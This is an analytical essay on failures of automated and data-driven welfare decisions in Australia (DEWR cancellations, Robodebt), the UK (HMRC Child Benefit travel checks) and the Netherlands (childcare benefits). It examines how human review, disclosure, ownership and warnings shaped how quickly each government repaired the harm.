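DEWR resumed some penalties before it had finished repairing the framework or introducing the new human decisions. On 26 October 2026 it restarted cancellations for people who do not get back in touch within four weeks, and suspensions for people who refuse work. Simon Duggan, the head of the department, says in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026) that the cancellations that affected the 964 people will stay paused until DEWR has introduced "enhanced human decision making", probably in the first quarter of 2027. The government has set aside A$44 million for the repair, most of it for human decision-makers (The Point, 2026).

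Welfare groups had urged the government not to restart the penalties, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). The type that came back first led to more than 80,000 cancellations in one year, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026), far more than the 985 that prompted the first investigation. The Centre, which campaigns against these penalties, also claims in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) that the system can cancel a payment under the resumed rules without human oversight. In its August statement, DEWR made the restart depend on software changes, better guidance and extra safeguards, but it promised enhanced human decisions only for the penalties that remain paused.

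### The check that the UK tax authority dropped

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents must normally live in the UK to receive it, but HMRC may not hear from them between a child's birth and 16th birthday. To find people who had moved abroad, HMRC asked the Home Office to check claimants against airline passenger data. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what followed.

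HMRC knew that the travel data could not prove where anyone lived. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so a family that cancels a holiday can appear to have left the country. A family that flies out and returns by ferry can appear to still be abroad.

In a pilot between March and December 2024, the Home Office checked a random sample of 200,000 Child Benefit claimants and identified 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed a few for reasons such as death, and experienced staff then looked up the rest in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax. HMRC continued to pay those who seemed to have kept a job in the UK. It immediately suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them for evidence. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries.

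HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from tax credits, a benefit that was closing, for the full rollout. They were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff instead. It considered the PAYE check too complicated for temporary staff, because the check takes some judgement: income on the system might be a pension or come from a foreign employer. At a workshop in May 2025, staff decided to move the check to the end of the process, after HMRC had already stopped the claimant's payment.

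Two other changes made the problem worse. People who had travelled to most European countries now got a 14-page letter with over 70 questions instead of the six-page letter. The Home Office data also covered possible absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only after the rollout had begun.

HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025 and suspended payment in every case.

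| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%), before any suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Found eligible in another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

An earlier PAYE check could have protected the 5,327 claimants whom HMRC later cleared by looking at their employment, but the other 8,829 eligible claimants would still have lost their payments for a time, because HMRC suspended payments before making enquiries. The same flaw in the pilot left 1,411 eligible families without money during the enquiry. HMRC took the pilot's high share of ineligible claims as confirmation that immediate suspension was justified.

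HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment manually. That may be accurate, but the staff had little information beyond the travel match. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power (they could affect the outcome) without epistemic access (enough information to judge the case).

### Were 59% or 71% of the claimants eligible?

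The National Audit Office puts the share of eligible claimants in the first rollout at 59%, while HMRC has given 71%. The auditors' figure covers every match that HMRC investigated, including the people cleared through PAYE and the 3% still undecided in April 2026. They warn that HMRC's published figures are largely based on the enquiries it opened.

That difference matters a great deal for the pilot, where the PAYE check removed people before HMRC opened an enquiry, but much less for the first rollout, where HMRC opened an enquiry into all 23,794 cases. The gap there is more likely due to timing, because HMRC cleared eligible people quickly and took longer to confirm that others were ineligible. By the end of December 2025, it had completed 93% of the eligible cases but only 10% of the ineligible ones, so about 94% of the completed cases were eligible. By the end of February, that share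 had fallen to around 64%, so it would have passed 71% in January or February. This is an inference from the completion dates, not HMRC's explanation.

The 59% confirmed as eligible may include some ineligible people. During the rollout, HMRC began to accept some claimants' word over the telephone, without documents, and the auditors think this probably made it easier to confirm eligibility.

### Fixed in two to four weeks

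Claimants' calls to HMRC rose from 403 in the week of 22 September to 2,156 in the week of 13 October. Newspapers and the parliamentary committee that oversees HMRC took up the complaints. HMRC realised around the middle of October that it had to act, and within two to four weeks it had made these changes:

- It stopped opening new enquiries.
- It trained the temporary staff to do a simplified PAYE check on every open case, and restored 5,327 payments by mid-November without asking those claimants for anything more.
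- It let other claimants confirm by telephone that they were eligible.
- It apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply, and offered compensation to anyone who could show financial loss or distress.

HMRC had completed 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November. This was quick compared with Australia, but the delay of a week or two still affected many people. HMRC opened more enquiries in the week of 20 October than in any other, and nearly a quarter of all suspensions came in that week or the next.

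There is little evidence on how claimants fared. HMRC could not tell the auditors the average time people had waited for their money. It pointed to the low number of complaints and to its compensation payments, which came to £3,200 for 51 people by April 2026. Low compensation may mean that few people suffered a loss, or that few applied or could prove what a missed payment had cost them.

Rebuilding the process took longer than the emergency repair. HMRC restarted the process in March 2026 with the PAYE check back at the beginning. It now gives people at least a month to reply before it suspends anything, excludes claimants in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and uses ferry and rail data as well as flights. At first it opened no more than 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled every case. It raised the number to 100 in the second half of April, compared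 with over 5,000 a week at the peak in October 2025.

### What separates weeks from years

Comparing the two cases rules out some simple explanations, but two cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially when they come from different countries and legal systems.

| Condition | UK Child Benefit | Australian cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| Had the check existed before? | Yes, in the pilot | No |
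| Could staff do it? | Temporary staff learned a simpler version | Staff had never had to exercise this discretion |
| Was there a list of the people affected? | Yes, 23,794 | Yes, 964 |
| Could the organisation reverse the harm? | Mostly, by restoring and backdating payments | Only partly, because the weeks without income had passed |
| Who could order the change? | One organisation | Two agencies, which also relied on contracted companies |
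| Was there public pressure? | Within weeks | Not until more than two years after the error began |

The number of people affected does not explain the difference. HMRC had almost 25 times as many cases as DEWR and cleared most of the eligible ones within a month of noticing the problem. Both organisations had a list of the people affected, so a list may be necessary for a quick repair but is not enough.

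The kind of question that was missing probably explains more. Tax records often show whether a person has a job in the UK, and a temporary worker can learn to check them, but no record shows whether it is right to cancel that person's payment. DEWR first had to establish what the law required, then decide which circumstances should count, how officials would learn about them, and how the system would wait for a decision. HMRC had settled the equivalent points in its pilot.

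HMRC's reason for dropping the check is also open to doubt. It had judged PAYE too difficult for temporary staff, yet within weeks the same staff were checking thousands of cases. The simplified check was less thorough and tended to favour the claimant, which HMRC might not have accepted when planning the rollout. But an organisation that lacks experts can ask whether a cruder check is better than none, particularly if payments continue when the result is unclear.

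HMRC acted quickly once the problem was public because it could change the letters, the checks and the payments without another body's agreement. It did so even though, according to an internal audit, the exercise had no senior responsible owner. A directorate took charge of the process only in January 2026, after the emergency repair. The lack of an owner helps to explain how a workshop could remove an important safeguard without anyone senior weighing the risk. In Australia, responsibility was divided. DEWR controlled the policy and the software, but officials in another agency made the decisions and private companies supplied much of the evidence.

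Public pressure depended on whether people could recognise the error. A mother in Belfast who had never moved abroad knew at once that HMRC was wrong, but the Australian job seekers had no comparable way to tell. Organisations should not expect outside pressure to reveal errors of law, or errors in scores that nobody can check. They have to look for these themselves, for example by tracing each automated step back to the section of law that permits it whenever that section changes.

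Both organisations could have stopped the harm much sooner than they could repair its cause. Pausing a process takes only a decision and a way to carry it out, while adding a human check requires trained staff, software and guidance. An organisation that treats the two as a single task may leave the faulty process running until the new check is ready.

### Can staff still do the work?

An organisation can fall back on human judgement only if it still employs people who can exercise that judgement. HMRC had such people, but they were busy elsewhere. In other organisations, people may be in the right place but have lost some of the skill.

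The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 to spot these growths. Doctors then used the tool in some examinations and not in others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

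In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may find fewer adenomas even if they have lost no skill. The patients examined without AI may also have differed from those in the earlier period. Even with the tool, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. If the tool helps, this suggests that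 the patients or the working conditions had changed.

The study therefore gives a reason to test for lost skill, but it does not show how much skill doctors lose or whether practice restores it. It also concerns a visual task that doctors perform many times a week. A benefits official who has stopped assessing claims might forget different things, such as which documents are easy to misread, and might forget them more slowly.

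Before adding a human check, an organisation can test its staff on cases with known answers, without the system's output and in the time the new process would allow. The Australian case calls for a different test, because officials had no discretion under the old law and so could not practise using it. DEWR could ask several officials to decide the same cases separately and see how often they agree. Frequent disagreement would mean the guidance is too vague, even if each official is competent.

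### Suppliers and closed software

An organisation that buys its software may be unable to inspect or change it. A court case about teachers in Houston, Texas, shows how this can stop a human check from working. The school district used a statistical model from the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and used the scores to help decide whose contracts to end. SAS treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers.

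In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. The district did not verify the scores either. It had told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's score. The judge let the teachers' due process claim go forward, and the two sides later settled.

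Adding a reviewer in Houston would have achieved little. A head teacher could have disagreed with a score from what they had seen in the classroom, but could not have checked whether the data behind it were wrong. The cost of a correction also gave the district a reason not to look for errors. A buyer has the most influence over the contract's terms before it signs. It can ask for access to the code or an independent test, an agreed price for correcting single cases, and the right to add a step between the system's output and its effect.

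Service contracts can cause similar delays. In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that DEWR had not updated its contract and guidelines for employment service providers by March 2025, eight months after it paused the cancellations. Revised guidelines that mentioned the pause appeared only in June.

The quality of the new human decision also depends on the providers, because they hold most of each job seeker's history. The Ombudsman found that the background notes they passed to Services Australia were often minimal and generic. Between July and September 2024, 61% of the decisions that someone was not capable of meeting their obligations rested on newly disclosed information that was not in the file. Officials often learned it because the job seeker was able and willing to explain personal problems to a stranger. If DEWR adds a discretionary decision at the end of the process without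 improving these notes, the official may be able to spare someone but find no reason in the file to do so.

HMRC's difficulty with the five-year data shows that a supplier can be another government department. The agreement between the two departments allowed the Home Office's change, and the share of claimants flagged stayed about the same, so HMRC had no obvious sign that the data had changed. Checking the oldest absence in each batch would have revealed this.

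### Savings that depend on speed

Organisations often justify automating a process by forecasting how much money it will save, and then set budgets and staffing to match the forecast. A human check reduces the number of cases that staff can process, so managers who add one may have to admit that the forecast was wrong.

HMRC expected the travel data to save £366 million over five years, and estimated that this and some smaller exercises would together save £14 for every £1 spent. The savings depended on finding about 75,000 ineligible claims, or 15,000 a year. HMRC would have to open about 470 enquiries a week if 61% of them revealed an ineligible claim, as in the pilot, or about 760 if only 38% did, as in the first rollout. From April 2026 it allowed 100 a week, which would find around 3,200 ineligible claims a year even at the pilot's rate.

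HMRC has said it expects to increase the number of enquiries enough to leave long-term savings broadly unchanged. It may manage this safely, because choosing cases better would produce more results from each enquiry. But the forecast gives managers a reason to remove the cap before they know whether the new checks work at a higher volume. The first rollout went wrong only when HMRC increased the numbers after the pilot.

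Speed and checking conflict because checks need staff. If a proper PAYE check took ten minutes (an invented figure), checking the 5,240 new enquiries in HMRC's busiest week would have taken about 873 hours, or the full working week of 25 people. Their wages would have been modest next to the £60 million that HMRC thinks it saved from the first rollout. HMRC's main obstacle was that it did not have 25 suitable people in October 2025.

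HMRC's performance measures made the conflict harder to see. During the first rollout, HMRC tracked how many claims were wrong and how much money it had kept from going to ineligible people. It counted calls but set no targets for how eligible claimants fared, such as how many days they went without payment. Wrongful suspensions therefore barely showed up in these figures until people began to call. The National Audit Office recommended that HMRC monitor claimants' experience alongside the savings. A savings forecast could also account for wrongful suspensions from the start by subtracting their cost, including the staff time needed to answer over 22,500 calls.

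In Australia, the software stopped a payment as soon as an official recorded a failure, so recording the failure also imposed the penalty. To add the second decision, DEWR has to separate these steps, and the system needs a new state in which a failure is on record but has no consequence yet. DEWR must also decide how long a case can stay in that state, whether payments continue in the meantime, and what happens if no official reaches the case in time. If the system then cancels the payment automatically, people will again lose payments without a second decision whenever there is a backlog.

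### Judging a decision that someone has already made

A reviewer who joins a running system usually starts from an existing result. The experiments with radiologists and other doctors showed that a wrong suggestion can strongly influence people who see it before they decide. The organisation may also have acted on the result before the reviewer sees it, for example by sending a letter or stopping a payment.

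When DEWR reviewed the 964 cancellations, its officials had to judge whether each person would have kept the payment if someone had used the discretion lawfully at the time. By December 2025 they had recommended immediate compensation for 651 people. The remaining third may include many people whose payments an official would reasonably have cancelled. But each file already recorded a series of failures and a cancellation, which could have made cancellation look like the natural outcome to the reviewers. The figures don't show how much each explanation contributed.

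DEWR could run a small experiment to test whether the earlier cancellations influenced the reviewers. It could take a sample of the files, remove every trace of the cancellation, and mix them with files of people in the Penalty Zone who had kept their payments. Officials who did not know the outcomes would then decide each case afresh. If they spared noticeably more people than the original reviewers had, the cancellations had probably influenced the original reviewers.

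Pressure can also push reviewers the other way. In November 2025, HMRC's staff were reviewing thousands of suspended payments while newspapers and MPs demanded that they restore them. The simplified PAYE check favoured the claimant, and staff accepted answers by telephone. Under those conditions, it was reasonable to accept some wrong payments to get money to eligible families quickly, but the results are a poor guide to how accurate the same staff would be in normal work. HMRC could measure their accuracy more reliably in the restarted exercise if it gave the claimant's evidence, without the first official's conclusion, to the team checking every case.

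## Why do organisations keep using a system after warnings?

HMRC changed course within weeks of a surge in complaints, but the Australian government kept its Robodebt scheme running for almost three years after a similar surge. Government lawyers had first doubted that the scheme was legal five years before it ended. Robodebt was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, and used data matching and a fixed formula, not machine learning. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later traced who had received each warning and what they did with it.

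### How averaging created debts

The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for benefits law and policy. The Department of Human Services (DHS), now Services Australia, paid the benefits and designed and ran Robodebt. DHS compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the system averaged the employer's figure over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. Michigan's agency had similarly averaged quarterly wages.

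Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then stops work and claims a benefit. She truthfully reports no income for the second half.

| Income per fortnight | First 13 fortnights, working | Last 13 fortnights, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes | A$500 | A$500 |

The system would calculate that she had A$500 of undeclared income in each fortnight on benefit, or A$6,500 in all. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (invented figures), she would seem to owe A$2,600, and DHS could add a 10% penalty. In fact she would owe nothing, because the law based her benefit on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

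The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes a student who had worked full-time for six months before claiming, and whose earnings DHS spread over the whole year. The article also reports that around 53% of Australian casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied between pay periods. That same year, before the launch, DHS's own staff compared averaged debts with debts worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, so the figure does not show how many people owed nothing.

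### The checks that disappeared

*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a law blog post, reprints the Royal Commission's description of the earlier process. DHS had used mismatches only to choose about 20,000 files a year for review. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply exact pay details. Officers sometimes averaged income, but usually with the person's agreement that the average reflected their earnings.

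Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from its first three financial years alone. Officers working at the old pace would have needed 43 years to check them. DHS planned to remove its staff from most cases, so it stopped looking for evidence itself and made recipients supply it. Anyone who could not disprove the averaged figure got a debt. DHS could ask about income from five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed or would not help. DHS also left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online.

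Many people never responded, often because DHS had written to an old address. In the 2015 pilot, about 60% did not reply. Averaging was the normal outcome, although officials later defended it as a "last resort". By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process.

In early 2017 DHS put staff back into the process by requiring a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income. This did little to fix the problem, because staff still had no evidence of what the person had earned each fortnight. Over the next three financial years, DHS used averaging in between 52% and 66% of the debts it calculated, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

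### Five years of warnings

In November 2014, DSS's own lawyers advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reports that there is no evidence that DSS passed this advice on to DHS at the time. But in January 2015, DSS officials told DHS that the proposal would need new legislation. DHS responded by removing the references to averaging from its draft. The brief that the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed in February still mentioned the need for legislation. The version that went to Cabinet in March stated that no legislation was needed and that the way of assessing income would not change. The ministers who approved the spending would therefore not have known about the lawyers' objection unless they had already heard of it. The Royal Commission criticised Morrison for not asking why the legal position had changed.

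Staff at DHS also objected. Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that in 2014 an assistant director, Tenille Collins, had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her supervisor and an internal help desk that the new process did not gather enough information to calculate a debt. She then went to her directors, and in January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. Campbell emailed staff the same day to assure them that the department had not changed how it assessed income. The Royal Commission found that this was untrue and that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

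People with debts could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. From 2016, some of its members set debts aside because an average could not prove what a person had earned. DHS's appeals manager knew of an important ruling of this kind from March 2017, and its chief counsel, Annette Musolino, knew by May. DHS disagreed with such rulings but did not appeal. It recalculated the debt of each person who won but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily find and use them.

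The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an inquiry in January 2017 that covered the scheme's legality. DSS officials met his staff without mentioning the 2014 advice. They then got new advice from someone who had helped write it, which supported averaging as a last resort, and sent him only the new advice. When he pressed for more, they gave him the 2014 advice but falsely told him that DHS had since changed the process. In April he reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. His report made the scheme harder to challenge, because ministers and officials cited it against critics.

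In 2018 DSS asked the law firm Clayton Utz whether averaging was lawful. The firm sent a draft in August advising that it was not. DSS paid the bill but never asked for a final version, and officials gave the Royal Commission conflicting accounts of who had known about the draft.

Court cases ended the practice. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, and within days DHS recalculated it. In March, government lawyers told DHS that she had a good chance of winning on averaging and suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. DHS took five months to prepare the request. In September the Solicitor-General advised that an average alone could not establish a debt. Renée Leon, by then head of the department, took another five weeks to tell her minister. On 19 November 2019, eight weeks after the opinion, the government announced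 that it would stop raising debts solely from averages. It then settled a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, with a court declaration confirming the legal point.

### What kept the scheme going

The Australian government kept using Robodebt partly because it had already budgeted for the savings. It expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and in late 2016 it relied on an expansion of such measures to help balance the budget. Ending the scheme would have left a gap for ministers to fill or explain. The Royal Commission concluded that, because of the focus on savings, stopping was never an option for the Department of Human Services. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services in 2017, also believed that Cabinet's decision bound him, although he could have taken the problem back to senior colleagues. The scheme continued even after it became clear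 that it would never reach its target. According to Eureka Street's *Robodebt*, it cost the government A$565.2 million instead of raising the expected A$1.7 billion.

Officials also had reasons to fear legal advice that would show the debts were unlawful. In January 2017 Campbell's temporary stand-in asked for legal advice on averaging, which DHS had never obtained. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop work on the request because she worried that the Ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful. It also inferred that Musolino avoided recommending outside advice in 2017 because senior managers did not want it. By 2018, recommending it would have raised the question of why she had not done so earlier. Delay can therefore lead to more delay, because admitting the problem becomes more embarrassing each month.

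The evidence for fear of legal liability, as opposed to embarrassment, is less direct. Leon testified that in November 2019 she advised the minister, Stuart Robert, to apologise and admit the error, and that he refused. The Royal Commission thought he probably meant that the government would look for other ways to recover debts and would not admit a mistake. The government gave refunds only after the Solicitor-General advised in May 2020 that it was bound to lose a claim for the money. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion of debt.

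DHS had a financial incentive to settle cases one by one. The average refund was just under A$2,000, so conceding a typical case cost very little compared with the A$2.5 billion at stake if every averaged debt was ruled invalid. Settling can be right for the claimant, who gets an answer sooner, but according to the Attorney-General's Department, DHS also settled to avoid a ruling that would have applied to everyone.

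Finally, bad news weakened or disappeared on its way up. After the 2015 pilot, DHS officials drafted a brief for Campbell on the results but did not send it. One of them told the Royal Commission that staff were afraid to deliver bad news. In 2017 the consultants PwC almost completed a critical report that DHS had paid for, but the Royal Commission concluded that Campbell decided it should not be delivered. DHS told a later minister, Michael Keenan, that the legal basis was sound. Leon, who had not designed the scheme, was slow to pass on the Solicitor-General's opinion. The Royal Commission found no bad faith in the delay and suggested that a culture that discouraged unwelcome information may have affected her.

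Not everyone involved knew that the scheme was unlawful, and an official can contribute to years of delay by failing to ask a question, without doing anything corrupt. Two of the officials who developed the scheme had misread a section of the Act as permission to average, and the Royal Commission could not conclude that they had meant to mislead Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that Mark Withnell of DHS had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officials in 2015, as had Serena Wilson of DSS by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Campbell, Musolino and Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

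### Protected reporting

US aviation has a confidential reporting system for getting bad news out early, which NASA has run for the aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before it shares the lessons. The regulator cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. It also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days.

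A benefits office could copy this. A caseworker who had approved 200 flagged claims without reading them would have good reason to keep quiet if she expected to be punished. If she were protected from discipline, she might tell the office in time for someone to check the claims.

Protecting staff who raise concerns would not have been enough to stop Robodebt. Taylor gave her name and took her warning to the head of the department, but nobody had to act on it. Other staff felt silenced and some left the public service, according to Macdonald, so a confidential channel might have brought in more warnings. It would have been useful only if it led to someone outside the department who could demand the legal advice and insist on a reply.

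Critics object that protection from blame can shield wrongdoing. Aviation excludes crimes and deliberate violations from this protection, but in an office it is hard to tell whether a violation was deliberate. A manager who never asks for legal advice may be careless, or may be avoiding an answer she expects. Protection can also make prosecution harder. In the Robodebt case, the National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence, and key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal court. It could still publish its findings about them. An organisation could similarly protect people's reports from use in disciplinary cases, while remaining free to act on evidence it finds independently.

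### An owner who can stop the system

Several powerful people were in charge of Robodebt, but DSS was responsible for the law while DHS ran the scheme. A single owner with the power to pause it could have acted on the tribunal's rulings without waiting for the other department. That person should not also be responsible for the savings target, or they would face the same pressure as Campbell and her ministers. They could also cause harm if a false alarm led them to pause a system that was paying people on time.

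A rule about when the owner must decide would help with both problems. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends giving departments three months to finalise draft legal advice or record why they will not. Under this rule, DSS would have had to deal with the Clayton Utz draft by mid-November 2018, a year before averaging stopped, but it could have complied by recording a poor reason. A stronger rule would automatically pause new debts after serious legal doubts, unless the owner signed a statement explaining why they should continue. DEWR would have faced the same choice about its automatic cancellations in 2023, when lawyers first questioned them.

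### Independent investigation and disclosure

The Ombudsman was independent of both departments but relied on them for documents and for much of his understanding of the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a legal duty on departments and their staff to assist him, stronger powers to obtain information, and a log of communications between departments and his office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since implemented the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. A duty to assist makes lying riskier but does not prevent it, so an investigator also needs to test what officials claim. In 2017 the Ombudsman could have obtained his own legal opinion on averaging, or published the two conflicting pieces of advice and said the question was unresolved.

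Mandatory disclosure would spread the information more widely. The Royal Commission wanted departments to include with their budget proposals any legal advice about the need for new legislation, and the tribunal's successor to publish significant social security decisions. Ministers would at least have had to choose whether to ignore the 2014 advice if they had seen it. More recipients might have appealed on the same grounds as the March 2017 ruling if they had been able to read it.

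The main objection is that people may avoid learning what they would have to disclose. Officials could ask for advice orally, leave it in draft or never commission it. The unfinished Clayton Utz advice and the undelivered PwC report show that departments can do this even without a broad duty to publish. A notification deadline would have had a similar weakness in the Medicare portal case. Lawmakers can reduce this weakness by requiring regular audits that the organisation must publish whatever the results, and by tying disclosure to events outside the organisation's control, such as a tribunal ruling. Some officials will still write less down, so the law would have to treat missing records as a separate breach.

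### The settlements

Katherine Prygodicz and other recipients started a class action on the day the government announced the end of averaging. The government settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. Besides the refunds and cancelled debts, it agreed to pay A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021, he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) quotes his view that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

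Two years later, the Royal Commission's evidence weakened that explanation. The recipients' lawyers appealed against the settlement in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and A$60 million for administration (Attorney-General Rowland, *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*). The Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*).

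About 125,000 people had registered for a share, so the average payment would be A$3,800. The scheme's lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reports that Justice Jonathan Beach criticised officials as "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions. The new compensation is more than four times the first settlement's A$112 million, so officials postponed much of the cost by hiding evidence.

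### Australia's promised law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Departments would have to explain in plain language how they use automation, give people a clear way to seek review, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. A new or existing body would have the power to audit the systems. In November 2023 the Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

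The Attorney-General's Department did not begin consulting on the framework until November 2024, sixteen months after the Royal Commission reported, and it is unclear when a general law will take effect. A narrower change to privacy law is due to apply from 10 December 2026. It will require organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions those are. Under that rule, DHS would have had to disclose that a computer helped to raise debts, but not the averaging formula or the lawyers' doubts about it.

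## Why does it take years to put past decisions right?

The Australian government could refund most Robodebt money because the debts shared one faulty formula. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal has been harder to put right because officials wrongly demanded money from tens of thousands of parents for a variety of reasons. The recovery operation began in 2020 and had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, but thousands of parents are still waiting.

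### How a small mistake became a large debt

The Netherlands pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether the parent was entitled to it. Parents must pay part of the bill themselves. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000, and a mother has proof of paying only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000 (invented figures). The tax authority could demand the whole €10,000 back, although proof was missing for only €200. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this strict reading of the law until October 2019.

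Enforcement policy added to the harm. When investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud, the tax authority could stop benefits for all the agency's clients. If it decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, it refused them a personal payment plan, so they could not repay the debt in instalments they could afford.

From 2013 the tax authority used a learned model to help decide which parents to scrutinise. The model scored applications, and officials checked the riskiest ones by hand. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that using whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials were not told why an application had a high score. They therefore had no specific concern to check and could only search the file for something wrong,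 and under the strict rule a minor mistake could be enough.

The model influenced which parents were checked, but how much they lost depended largely on the law and its enforcement. Under a proportionate rule, the mother in the example might have had an unpleasant check and owed a small sum. The strict rule would still have ruined families without the model, though perhaps different ones. Officials also found many parents by investigating childminding agencies, which did not require a risk score.

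The compensation figures cannot show how much harm each of these causes did, because the government compensates parents for what officials did after selecting them, such as stopping a benefit without looking at the individual case, applying the law too harshly, or wrongly alleging gross negligence. Separate evidence of discrimination comes from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which had ruled on 31 parents' complaints by the end of 2025. It found indirect racial discrimination in 27, direct discrimination in one and none in three. These parents had complained because they suspected discrimination, so the rulings do not show how common it was among all victims.

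### Six steps to compensation

The government set up an agency, Uitvoeringsorganisatie Herstel Toeslagen (UHT), to compensate the parents. The figures below come from the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), and the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which contains the government's answers to MPs in March.

| Step | What happens | Result by the end of 2025, unless stated |
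|---|---|---|
| Application | The parent comes forward | 69,577 applications |
| First test | UHT checks quickly whether the parent is a victim | Missed 14,805 parents whom UHT later recognised (March 2026) |
| Full assessment | A caseworker examines each year with the parent | 43,753 recognised victims, including those from the first test |
| Objection | UHT reconsiders its decision | 19,903 objections, of which 8,703 were still open |
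| Court | A judge can order UHT to decide by a certain date | 17,937 orders, of which UHT missed 14,083 |
| Further damage | The parent claims for losses such as a home or a job | 3,348 parents compensated |

The first test missed about a third of all recognised victims. Of the parents who continued to a full assessment after a negative first test, roughly 43% turned out to be victims (calculated from the ministry's figures). Another 5,286 parents gave up after a negative result, and some of them were probably victims too. But the first test may have been more accurate than this suggests, because the full assessment often gave parents the benefit of the doubt when documents were missing.

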